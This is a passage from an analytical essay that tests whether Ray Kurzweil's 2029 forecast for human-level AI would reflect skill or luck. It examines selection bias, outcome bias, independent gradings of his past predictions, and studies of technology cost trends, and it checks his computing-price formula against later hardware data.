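These dates are close together, which reduces the problem of selection. Five forecasts from much the same curve of computing prices amount to far fewer than five independent tries, so admirers had fewer really different dates to choose among. But the closeness of the dates also means that Kurzweil has to share the credit. If AGI arrives in 2029, Moravec will have come about as close with a forecast he published eleven years earlier. Success would then support their shared approach more than anything special in Kurzweil's version of it.

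The wider pool is much more scattered. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor had given a range. Predictions were commonly fifty years apart, but 34 of the 95, or 36 percent, put human-level machines 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The fifteen predictions that had already failed clustered at much the same distance. People in every decade seem to have been comfortable predicting human-level machines in about twenty years.

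The paper's best-known conclusion, that experts do no better than anyone else, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the spreadsheet column the paper had used to identify experts actually recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Kurzweil and Moravec were each classified at least once as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54 percent of researchers working specifically on AGI had named a date 10 to 25 years ahead, against 47 percent of futurists and 27 percent of other AI researchers. The groups differ, although the data are sparse. The correction doesn't affect the findings that matter here, which are the scatter of the predictions and the overall preference for dates about twenty years away. The database probably exaggerates that preference among researchers in general,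 because it counts a survey of many people as one prediction but gives a separate entry to a person who publishes a bold date.

With 95 dates to choose from, a hit by somebody was almost inevitable. But people had picked out Kurzweil before Metaculus forecasts moved to 2029, well before they could know how his date would look. Hofstadter organised the Stanford symposium partly around his book in 2000, and the bet with Kapor followed in 2002. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala themselves used his sentence about 2029 as their example of a prediction that was already clear enough to check. In 2018 Everitt, Lea and Hutter named him first when they summarised the debate about dates in *AGI Safety Literature Review*.

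Some selection bias remains, because Kurzweil was famous partly for giving exact dates with great confidence, and others who did so are no longer discussed now that their dates have passed. If AGI had arrived in 2015, people would now be praising Vinge. Kurzweil also has more than one chance, since his admirers could count either a Turing test pass or AGI as the hit. Treating him as the best of three to five independent forecasters seems fair. That gives a ratio between 2.6 and 3.4, well below 4.8 but well above the 1.2 that a winner picked entirely afterwards would deserve.

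### Why bold hits can come from poor forecasters

Management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that a surprising forecast that comes true can be a sign of poor judgement, even though it looks more impressive than a safe one. They derived the result from a formal model and checked it in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's survey of economic forecasters.

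Extreme outcomes are rare, and most signals that point to them are false. A careful forecaster who sees one therefore moves only part of the way towards an extreme prediction. A forecaster who overreacts goes all the way, and so makes extreme predictions often. When an extreme outcome does happen, a disproportionate number of the people who predicted it will be forecasters who overreact.

Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, reported that in three years of newspaper data on interest rate and inflation forecasts, the people closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall, while those admired for one or two contrarian successes were wrong more often than not. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, who correctly forecast high inflation when the consensus forecast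 was low. He credited a visit to a maker of $250 jeans who couldn't keep up with demand. In the two preceding periods, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Lerch and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with two forecasters who have the same information. One makes the best possible use of it. The other, the "extremist", always adds 2.5 to that forecast, on a scale where the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. Over 10,000 cases the extremist's average error is 2.51, against 0.64 for the good forecaster. But if only the highest 5 percent of outcomes count, the extremist does better, with an error of 1.16 against 1.35, because grading forecasters only on extreme outcomes favors those who always predict them.

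This matters for Kurzweil because after a dramatic outcome, such as an early arrival of AGI, people look for whoever predicted it. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* reports that Fang extends the warning to people who foresee a wildly successful disruptive technology. If Kurzweil is a habitual optimist who would have named some year in the next forty whatever the evidence, he had a 1 in 8 chance of a hit, and the ratio in the simple example falls from 4.8 to 3.2.

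The comparison with these economists has limits. They were forecasting numbers that usually stay near their average, so a forecast close to the consensus was a good bet, but the arrival of AGI has no such average. The consensus among AI researchers has also tended lately to underestimate progress, and 2029 was not extreme among people who extrapolated computing trends, as Moravec's dates show. Denrell and Fang's result is a reason to give Kurzweil no extra credit for boldness, and it makes the rest of his record more important, but it is no reason to think he is a bad forecaster. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu's *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* cites growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait and that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. If Kurzweil has that skill, it should show in his other predictions too.

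### Judging the reasoning by the result

If the forecast came true in 2029, steps in his argument that looked like guesses in 1999 would also start to look like insight, even though the book had not changed.

Psychologists call this tendency outcome bias. In the first experiment of *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated the thinking behind medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician recommends a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, they rated the decision with the good outcome higher 44 percent of the time and lower 9 percent of the time. Seven of the eight students who were asked afterwards said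 that outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

A later experiment in the same paper used gambles, which involve no hidden information. Forty people read about a man who turns down a certain $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300. They knew that a fair roulette wheel would decide the outcome and that the man knew no more than they did. On a scale from −30 to 30, they rated his decision 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

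The original samples were small, but the effect has replicated. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Seeing only one version probably strengthened the bias, because nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it. It is also closer to Kurzweil's situation, in which readers will see only one outcome.

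Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which results should matter. If a judge can't see what the person deciding knew, a good result is some evidence that the decision-maker knew something useful. A result can also teach people about odds they didn't know, as drawing a few cards from an unfamiliar deck gives some idea of how many are red.

Kurzweil published his reasoning at length, so the first situation hardly applies. Readers can examine the curve, the threshold and the plan to copy the brain, and a hit shouldn't make a weak step look strong. The second applies much better, because nobody knew in 1999 how closely the arrival of AGI would follow the price of computing. If AGI arrives about when the price curve suggested, that is evidence of a connection, even if Kurzweil had poor grounds for expecting one. Outcome bias is therefore a reason to judge his argument separately from the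 truth of its central assumption. A hit should raise confidence in the assumption but barely change the assessment of the argument.

### The defender's reply

Kurzweil's defenders can object that this treats him like a gambler who got lucky once, even though he set the date early and kept it for decades against expert opinion.

Kurzweil deserves the most credit for fixing the date early. Armstrong and Sotala found a habit of predicting 16 to 25 years ahead, which in 1999 would have given a date between 2015 and 2024, entirely outside the window around 2029. Kurzweil said thirty years, so he wasn't simply repeating that habit. Ten years later the same habit would have given a date between 2025 and 2034, which covers the whole window. If the 36 percent of predictions in their database that fit the habit are spread evenly over those ten years, someone who drew a date from the database's pattern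 in 2009 would have scored a hit 18 percent of the time. Against that forecaster the likelihood ratio is only 2.2. Kurzweil gets the ratio of 4.8 because he committed himself before 2029 became an easy guess.

Making a forecast early also rules out hindsight, but not luck. The essay *Timing Technology* argues that people can often foresee a technology long before it arrives, but that bottlenecks make its exact timing too hard to predict. On that view, Kurzweil deserves more credit for expecting human-level AI in the first half of this century, when many thought it centuries away or impossible, than for naming the year. This seems largely right. His evidence could also best support the broader claim, since a steady curve can show that a threshold is decades away but is poor at showing which year a machine will cross it.

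Keeping the date deserves some credit, but less than people usually give it, because a forecast repeated for 25 years is still one forecast. Kurzweil's consistency does protect him from the charge of making repeated attempts. A forecaster who had named a new date every five years from 1999 to 2019 would have had five chances, and if they had been independent, one hit among them would have a ratio of 2.6. Kurzweil took one chance, so his ratio needs no discount for repeated attempts.

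Kurzweil's consistency is not in itself a sign of accuracy. A good forecaster changes a probability when new evidence comes in, and a great deal came in between 1999 and 2024, including the success of a kind of AI that he had not described. The good and bad news for his 2029 date may have cancelled out every time, or he may have become attached to a famous number. The fact that he never moved the date fits both explanations, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

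Holding out against expert opinion is the weakest of the three points, although it sounds the strongest. Everitt and colleagues compare Kurzweil's 2029 forecast with three surveys of researchers. The median dates were 2045 among people at a 2009 AGI conference, between 2040 and 2050 for the groups in a larger survey, and 2061 among those who had presented at leading conferences in 2015. His date was 11 to 32 years earlier than these medians.

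But the researchers could have given 2029 some chance even though their median was 2061. If they gave the five years around 2029 an 8 percent chance, a hit would favour Kurzweil over them by a factor of about 5, the same factor by which it favours him over a random guess. Both comparisons use the same hit, so a defender who treats beating chance and beating the experts as separate evidence counts it twice. Denrell and Fang's result also applies here, because stubborn people disagree with experts at least as readily as skilled people do.

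These points support a ratio of about 3 for a hit in the window. Someone who initially gave the method a 20 percent chance of reflecting skill would raise that to about 43 percent after one hit, and would still think luck slightly more likely. Three independent hits of that weight would raise it to about 87 percent.

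## Checking the other forecasts made by the same method

Kurzweil's 1999 book contains hundreds of predictions besides the one about the Turing test. He dated them to 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and several people have graded the ones for 2009 and 2019. The published scores range from 7 to 86 percent, so a reader has to know how each grader marked the predictions before using any of the scores.

### Four gradings of the record

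In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded his own predictions for 2009. He counted 147 and marked 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant not quite true yet but probably true within a year or two. The first two groups make up the 86 percent that Diamandis and others quote. Forecasters who mark their own work often do this well. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist describes a similar review of forecasts from the 1990s, in which 88 percent came out correct or essentially correct.

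In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the study of 95 dated AI predictions, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. He asked nine volunteers to rate them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. A statement that had come true by 2011 still counted. The volunteers rated 42 percent true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false, as shares of all their ratings. For a second group of volunteers, on a site called Youtopia, the shares were 30 percent and 57 percent. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, and the shares were 24 percent and 65 percent.

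Dan Luu, a software engineer, reviewed the track records of well-known futurists in 2022. For Kurzweil, he used Wikipedia's list of predictions as it stood when Diamandis cited it to support the 86 percent figure. He graded each prediction exactly as written, so one that joined two claims with "and" failed if either was false. He left out items too vague to grade and a few he didn't think worth looking up. Four of the remaining 59 were right, or 7 percent. Including three borderline cases as correct raises the score to 7 out of 62, or 11 percent.

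| Grading | Sample | Graders | Marking rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | Himself | A year or two late still counts | 86% |
| Armstrong, 2013 | 172 statements for 2009 | Nine volunteers | True or weakly true, by 2011 | 42% |
| Armstrong, 2013 | The same | Youtopia volunteers | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong, 2020 | 105 statements for 2019 | 34 volunteers | True or weakly true | 24% |
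| Luu, 2022 | 59 predictions, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | Himself | Every part true, as written | 7% |

### Why the scores differ

Part of the gap between Kurzweil's 86 percent and Luu's 7 percent comes from the samples, because Luu did not mark the same 147 predictions. More than half of the Wikipedia list Luu used concerns 2019, and those predictions had to hold up for twenty years rather than ten. Armstrong's two gradings give the best idea of how much the longer span matters, because both used the same book and the same scale. The score fell from 42 percent at ten years to 24 percent at twenty. The volunteers were different people, though, and the Youtopia group's 30 percent for 2009 suggests that some of the fall may reflect stricter graders.

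The graders also divided the text differently. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list splits this into two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half credit, for the statement that local roads would stay mostly conventional. Under Luu's rule the whole prediction would fail. If a forecaster gets 70 percent of claims right, and the claims are independent, grading them in groups of three that must be entirely right lowers the score to 0.7³, or 34 percent.

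Kurzweil's allowance for lateness matters most for the 2029 forecast. He defends it by saying that he gave decades rather than exact years, and that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. He made a film in which an AI fails Kapor's test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil writes that Kapor would win the money in that case, but that his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". That is a fair reply to someone who thinks the test is centuries away, but it also makes the forecast easier to fulfill. A year picked at random from sixty would fall within four years of 2029 about 15 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the five-year window used earlier.

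Luu thinks even Armstrong's scores are too high. Armstrong added up all the ratings, and Luu objects that the total means little when volunteers can skip statements. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each statement, and found that only 3 of the 105 statements for 2019 came close enough to "true" to count as true. The objection is good for 2009, when the typical volunteer rated about a third of the list. It is much weaker for 2019, because 24 of the 34 volunteers rated every statement and supplied 82 percent of the ratings. Averaging also pushes disputed statements towards the middle of the scale. By Luu's measure, only 32 of the 105 statements count as false, although half of all the individual ratings were "false".

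Overall, between a third and a half of Kurzweil's ten-year predictions were at least roughly right, as were about a quarter of his twenty-year ones. Nobody knows how good that is, because nobody asked other informed people in 1999 to predict the same things. Armstrong considers even 30 percent far better than chance, since many of the predictions were specific. Under Luu's stricter marking, Kurzweil falls between two other futurists, Michio Kaku at 3 percent and Patrick Dixon at 10 percent. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of nine predictions right, but most of them looked only five to ten years ahead. Luu also chose Yegge because he remembered him as a good forecaster.

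### Three predictions read strictly and leniently

Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion calculations per second by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest machine in the world was still nearly eight times too slow, but IBM was already building one of that speed to start work in 2012. The prediction was wrong on a strict reading, though close on a lenient one. Saying that he was about three years late on a forecast of about ten years is more useful than marking it true or false. That error is small for many purposes, but a proportional delay on a thirty-year forecast would turn 2029 into 2038.

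He also predicted that people would commonly use telephones that translate speech. He concedes that none was on sale in June 2009, but points out that phone apps that did this were popular by the end of the year. Luu answers that the technology was "basically hopeless in 2010" and still poor in 2022. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 thought that translation apps had become usable in ordinary conversation only in the previous few years. So the prediction was right if it required only that a product exist, but roughly ten years early if the product had to work well enough for most people to rely on it.

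The third case is different because waiting longer doesn't settle it. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct. His evidence includes music players clipped to blouses, phones in shirt pockets and a travel jacket with eighteen pockets for gadgets. On a strict reading, a phone in a pocket isn't embedded in clothing. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* criticizes the same looseness in his 2005 forecast that computers would disappear by 2010. Kurzweil meant that tiny processors would be built into other objects, so he could claim to be right even while computers sat on desks everywhere.

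Lenient marking is reasonable for the supercomputer forecast because anyone can measure how late the machine was. It is much less reasonable for the clothing forecast because it changes what Kurzweil predicted. An AGI that arrived in 2032 would be late, as the supercomputer was, but counting a machine that could do only most cognitive tasks in 2029 would change the prediction, as lenient marking does for the clothing.

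### Which kinds of prediction came true

Kurzweil says that the law of accelerating returns covers the price and capacity of information technology, and that his most important predictions may be the graphs themselves. An overall percentage is a poor test of the law, since it mixes those graphs with guesses about roads, schools and sex. Luu's score is especially unsuitable because it leaves out the predictions about computing capacity, which are closest to Kurzweil's method. Luu excluded them because he considers raw calculations per second a meaningless measure.

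Those predictions had mixed results. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a trillion calculations per second in 2009, and Luu accepts that this was technically true. For 2019 he expected $4,000 to buy 20 quadrillion. That is a 5,000-fold improvement per dollar in ten years, or a doubling about every ten months. Kurzweil's 2024 book gives a doubling time of sixteen months, which would have produced about a 180-fold improvement, so by his own later figure the 2019 prediction was about 28 times too high. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a post on a personal blog, estimates from a high-end Apple desktop that it was about a thousand times too high. Other hardware offered cheaper calculations, so the true gap was probably smaller.

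The error came from assuming that the growth rate itself would keep rising. An exponential with a constant rate would have been much more accurate. Luu writes that engineers at the time widely expected growth to slow, because shrinking transistors would soon stop making processors faster at the old rate, and that universities were teaching this to undergraduates.

Predictions about products did worse than predictions about capacity. Kurzweil was right that portable computers would replace desktops as the main kind, and worldwide laptop sales passed desktop sales in 2008. But he wrongly expected computer-driven cars to be normal by 2019, chips to be made of carbon nanotubes, and paper books to be almost obsolete. His predictions about virtual reality did worst. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of the 105 statements for 2019. They marked all five false, and all five depended on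 virtual reality being convincing and popular. One wrong assumption about displays and touch was enough to make them all false, so they hardly count as five separate failures. The same applies to groups of successes that depend on a single trend.

The reader who commented on Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil did better on software than on hardware or biology. Speech recognition and live captions arrived, though late, and massively parallel neural networks came into wide use. Few people in 1999 would have expected this from the methods then available, so it is probably the most impressive part of his record and the part most relevant to AGI. But it is also some evidence against crediting the graph for his success, since the commenter doubted that anyone could have reached these predictions by extending the trends in 1990s translation and speech software.

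Kurzweil's most accurate predictions about society depended little on exponential growth. Someone who had never heard of his law of accelerating returns could safely have made them. The volunteers' highest-rated statement for 2019 was that the human underclass would remain an issue, and the next was that privacy would be a major political concern despite strong encryption. Luu gives Kurzweil credit for saying that there would be no global economic collapse, but calls such correct predictions boring.

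Kurzweil's forecasts are weakest in medicine. In 1999 he predicted a life expectancy of over a hundred by 2019. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within ten years. Luu finds that it actually rose by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Life expectancy had been rising in roughly a straight line or slowing down, so Kurzweil had no exponential trend to extend.

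### Tests on dozens of technologies

Kurzweil's record can't show whether trend extrapolation works in general, because he chose the trends and added his own ideas about their effects. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested extrapolation separately in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. They collected cost and production data for 62 technologies, including transistors, chemicals, solar panels and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They then used hindcasting, in which they fitted a formula to the data up to a given year and compared its forecasts with what happened afterwards. They repeated this for many starting years and six formulas.

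One formula was a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. Errors grew at an increasing rate as forecasts extended further ahead. With data up to 2009, Moore's law gave a forecast of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for household solar electricity in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 it gave 2 cents, with an expected error of a factor of about five.

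These results support exponential extrapolation more broadly than Kurzweil does. He says that his law does not apply outside information technology, but Nagy and colleagues found that beer followed the same kind of curve as computer memory, only more slowly. They also found a reason to distrust his accelerating curve, which has an extra term to make it bend upwards. A formula that combined time and production fitted past data well, but its extra terms had let it follow accidents in the data, and it forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

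Moore's and Wright's laws performed alike because production usually grew exponentially as well. Under Moore's law, cost falls with time whatever people do, while under Wright's law, progress depends on people continuing to buy and build more. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) shows that when one of the laws is far off, the other is usually off in the same direction by a similar amount, so their agreement is not much reassurance.

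Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had clearly been getting cheaper. For each, they took the average yearly change over five years and projected it forwards, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. In their simplest model, cost follows a steady trend plus a random shock each year, and the shocks add up. The expected squared error, measured against the size of a typical yearly shock, is then

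(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ comes from the accumulated shocks. The τ²/m comes from having estimated the trend slightly wrong, a mistake that gets worse every year. With m = 5, the expected squared error is 2.4 after one year, 60 after ten and 200 after twenty. Taking square roots, the typical error after twenty years is about nine times the error after one.

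The real errors grew in this pattern, but their squares were about twice as large as the model predicted, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond adjusted the model for this. They also found some evidence that costs fall more slowly than the trend predicts beyond eleven years, although few of their records were long enough to test this. Technologies that improved faster, as computing has, were also less predictable.

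Their adjusted formula gives a rough idea of how precise Kurzweil's price curve could have been. In their data, transistor costs fell by about 39 percent a year over 38 years. For a forecast thirty years ahead, ten years further than they tested, one standard deviation is a factor of 11 in cost. At the average rate, costs take about 4.8 years to fall that far. So even someone who knew exactly how cheap computing had to become would be uncertain about the date by nearly five years either way.

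That is the same standard deviation that the example of luck and skill needed to give Kurzweil a 40 percent chance of a hit, and it comes from the price curve alone. If how much computing a mind needs is also uncertain by a factor of ten, the standard deviation rises to about 6.7 years, and the chance of landing in the five-year window falls to about 29 percent. The likelihood ratio for a hit then drops from 4.8 to 3.5, before any allowance for the software.

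### Why a cost trend is not a date for a capability

The tests measure the cost of a unit that people can already buy, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity, not when a new ability will appear. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launches, includes a central scenario in which the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit falls from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. Even if that is exactly right, it doesn't give a date for a town on Mars, which also needs life support, a reason to go and people willing to pay. Cheap launches make the town more likely, and it probably won't be built before they are available.

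A price curve is most useful for ruling out dates that are too early. Once enough computing is affordable, a capability may follow immediately, decades later, or never. In many of Kurzweil's failed predictions about products, processors were fast enough, but the products lacked good displays, reliable sensors or willing customers.

The choice of technologies also limits what the tests can show. Farmer and Lafond dropped the 13 that had no clear trend of improvement, including nuclear power, which had been getting more expensive. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means their results apply to trends that already exist. The results support Kurzweil's decision to trust the long trend in computing over people who expected it to stop, but they don't support treating medicine or virtual reality as if it had a similar trend.

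### The forecasts still open

Several of Kurzweil's other forecasts fall due at about the same time as AGI or later.

| What he expects | By when | Year of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A life expectancy of 120 | 2029 | 1999 |
| Longevity escape velocity | About 2032 | 2025 |
| Largely overcoming disease and ageing | The end of the 2030s | 2024 |
| Nanorobots that connect the brain to computers | The 2030s | 2024 |
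| The singularity, with human intelligence multiplied a millionfold | 2045 | 2005 |

Longevity escape velocity is the point at which medicine adds at least a year to a person's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. Kurzweil said in the 2025 talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* that careful people already get back as much as four months a year. He has moved this date, unlike his AGI date. In 2001 he expected the point within ten years, by 2016 he was saying 2029, and he now says 2032. Luu's complaint that the date recedes by more than a year every year was true up to 2016, but the date has moved by only three years in the nine since.

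Specialists remain doubtful. Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, reports that the longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey gives about even odds by the mid-to-late 2030s and that the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050, though both are optimists. The gerontologist S. Jay Olshansky thinks dramatic life extension is implausible this century. Gefen (2026), in *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*, describes scientists as intrigued but "far from convinced".

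A hit in 2029 should raise confidence in these forecasts somewhat, mainly because of what AGI could do. Kurzweil expects AI to design drugs and test them on simulated biology in hours instead of years. That becomes more plausible if AGI exists, whether or not Kurzweil predicted it. But showing that a treatment extends life still requires waiting to see whether people live longer, and AGI arriving in 2029 would leave only three years before 2032.

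A correct 2029 forecast would be much weaker evidence of Kurzweil's judgement in medicine, where his record is mostly bad. It would also be weak evidence for his forecast that nanorobots will connect brains to machines in the 2030s. He expected researchers to reach AGI by studying the brain in great detail, which would also have helped engineers build that connection. If AGI comes from a different kind of research, engineers could have it in 2029 and still know too little about the brain to build the connection in the 2030s.

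The 2045 forecast depends on that connection, because Kurzweil's singularity requires people to merge with AI. In October 2024 Diamandis asked him why the singularity should take another sixteen years after human-level AI when computing power was doubling so quickly. Kurzweil replied that progress would be exponential rather than sudden, and that he did not expect AI to improve itself explosively. Someone persuaded by the 2029 forecast coming true could therefore reasonably expect vastly superhuman AI before 2045 and the merger with it after 2045.

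In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test and life expectancy would reach 120. Life expectancy is now close to 80, so even if AGI arrives on time, his life expectancy forecast will almost certainly be about forty years too high.

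## Checking each step of the derivation against what happened

Unlike his life expectancy forecast, Kurzweil's AI forecast rested on an exponential trend, which he published in enough detail to check. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) estimates the brain's computing capacity, gives a formula for the price of computing, and describes how he expected engineers to produce the software. He relied on the same argument in his 2002 essay on the bet with Kapor.

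### The argument in numbers

He begins with the brain, which he credits with 100 billion neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second at each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

He then needs the year in which $1,000 will buy that much computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century and matched them with a formula, in which Y is the year:

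calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 1900, the power of 3.4 is 1, so the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, and $1,000 buys one calculation every 100,000 seconds, or a little over a day. For 2000, the exponent is 9.4, and $1,000 buys 2.5 billion calculations per second. For 2023, 3.4 to the power 1.23 is about 4.505, so the exponent is 27.03 − 11 = 16.03, and $1,000 buys about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The formula reaches the brain's 2 × 10¹⁶ late that year, and Kurzweil gives the date as "around the year 2023".

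An ordinary exponential has a fixed doubling time, but in this formula it shrinks from nearly three years in 1930 to about fifteen months in 1999 and eleven months in 2023. Kurzweil explains the acceleration by feedback. He assumes that the power of a computer at a fixed price is proportional to what engineers know about building computers, and that they gain knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have. Power then grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, engineers have more machines as well as better ones, so the growth rate rises. The algebra he prints for this last step is wrong because it makes the growth rate rise linearly. His assumptions make it rise exponentially, as it does in the curve he fitted, so the error doesn't affect his dates.

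Kurzweil called cheap hardware necessary but not sufficient. He thought the best way to get the software was to reverse-engineer the brain region by region and run refined versions of its methods on much faster electronics. His main example was Lloyd Watts's computer model of the brain's auditory pathways, which could already locate and identify sounds. He argued that engineers would not have to copy every connection, because the brain's initial design has to fit into the genome, whose non-redundant part he put at about 100 million bytes.

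### From cheap hardware to 2029

The formula covers only hardware. It gives late 2023 for a $1,000 computer with a brain's capacity, and Kurzweil has no formula for the six years from then to the end of 2029.

In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil wrote that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by around 2020, and that people would have "largely mastered" the software by 2029. The 2001 essay gives the hardware date as 2020 in one passage and 2023 in another, which leaves either nine or six years for the software. If Kurzweil had reached 2029 by adding a fixed number of years to the hardware date, moving that date by three years should have moved the software date too.

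Kurzweil could answer that the software had its own schedule, which AI Impacts reconstructs from his 2005 book. He wrote that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of the databases built from their scans were both doubling about once a year, and that working models of brain regions followed closely behind the data. These trends are exponential, but he did not work out how much resolution or how many models would be enough. He could date the hardware by finding where its curve crossed a threshold, but without a threshold for software, its curves can't give a date. AI Impacts finds it unclear whether software developed in this way would have been ready in time.

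The year may have a simpler origin in the layout of the 1999 book. Kurzweil grouped his predictions under a few widely spaced years, so he would probably have put an event he expected in the mid-2020s under 2029. This is a guess, but it fits his later defence that he was predicting decades rather than exact years. It would also explain how the fifty-year range he gave in 1990 became a single year, even though he couldn't measure how much work on the software remained.

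### What $1,000 bought

The hardware step is the easiest to check. In his 2024 TED talk, Kurzweil said the Google machine at the top of his graph performed 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000. His formula gives 83 times as much for 2023, the year the graph ends. He also mentioned a new Nvidia chip that performed half a trillion per dollar, about 1/46 of the formula's value for 2024.

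These figures are approximate. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review of Kurzweil's latest book, customers can only lease time on Google's chips, not buy them, so the price used in the graph had to be an estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has a broader measure based on the AI chips sold in each quarter. In early 2023 the average dollar bought 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second. A bit-operation count multiplies each operation by the number of bits in the numbers it uses, so for 8-bit numbers, a common size in AI, the figure is 70 billion operations per second per dollar. At that rate $1,000 bought 7 × 10¹³ operations per second, about 1/150 of what the formula gives.

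The gap has widened since. By the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about 1.75 × 10¹⁴ of the same operations, and the formula gave about 10¹⁷, roughly 600 times as many. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, while the formula has it more than doubling every year.

Counting calculations with 8-bit numbers is fair to Kurzweil, even though they are much simpler than those of an ordinary computer in 2001. His projections from 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations that a neural network needs, which he reckoned were at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. Epoch AI uses peak speeds from specification sheets and the price of the chip without the server, so real machines do worse. On the other hand, adjusting for inflation since 2001 would shrink the gaps, but by less than half.

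Kurzweil's own numbers also help show when the error arose. In his 2024 book, he writes that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2023 as in 2005. His formula rises about 220,000-fold over the same period, so it overestimated the growth in those years by a factor of about 20. The remaining factor of four was already there in 2005, and inflation accounts for part of it.

An 11,200-fold improvement in eighteen years is still enormous, and Kurzweil was right to expect the long trend to survive the end of any one way of making chips. But the straight line he credited on Science Friday means a constant growth rate, and his derivation used a line that curved upwards. In 2001 he had written that this upward curve was the surprising thing about his graph. The reader who reviewed his latest book measured the newer graph and found one doubling every 18.4 months on average over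 eighty years. At the sixteen-month rate that Kurzweil himself gives, $1,000 will not buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second until about 2033, or until late 2037 at Epoch AI's rate.

The $1,000 price is a weak part of the argument, because nothing in it requires that a household be able to afford the first human-level machine. At the end of 2025, chips with the computing capacity Kurzweil assumed for the brain cost about $115,000, a small purchase for a company. If he had asked when $1 million would buy that capacity, his formula would have given 2014.

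Budgets have grown much faster than price-performance. Kurzweil's model included rising spending on computation, but only as something that helps engineers design better computers. He did not treat it as growth in a single project's budget when he calculated his date. *The human mind and AI are now closer than ever* (2024), a review of his latest book, reports his claim that the computing used to train AI has doubled every 5.7 months since 2010, which is a factor of 4.3 a year. Price-performance supplied a factor of about 1.7 a year at Kurzweil's sixteen-month doubling time, or 1.4 at the 2.1 years in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*. Most of the rest had to come from companies buying more chips and running them for longer. In Epoch AI's sales figures, spending on the chips it tracks rose sixteenfold, from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the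 last quarter of 2025, while performance per dollar rose two and a half times.

### A smaller brain

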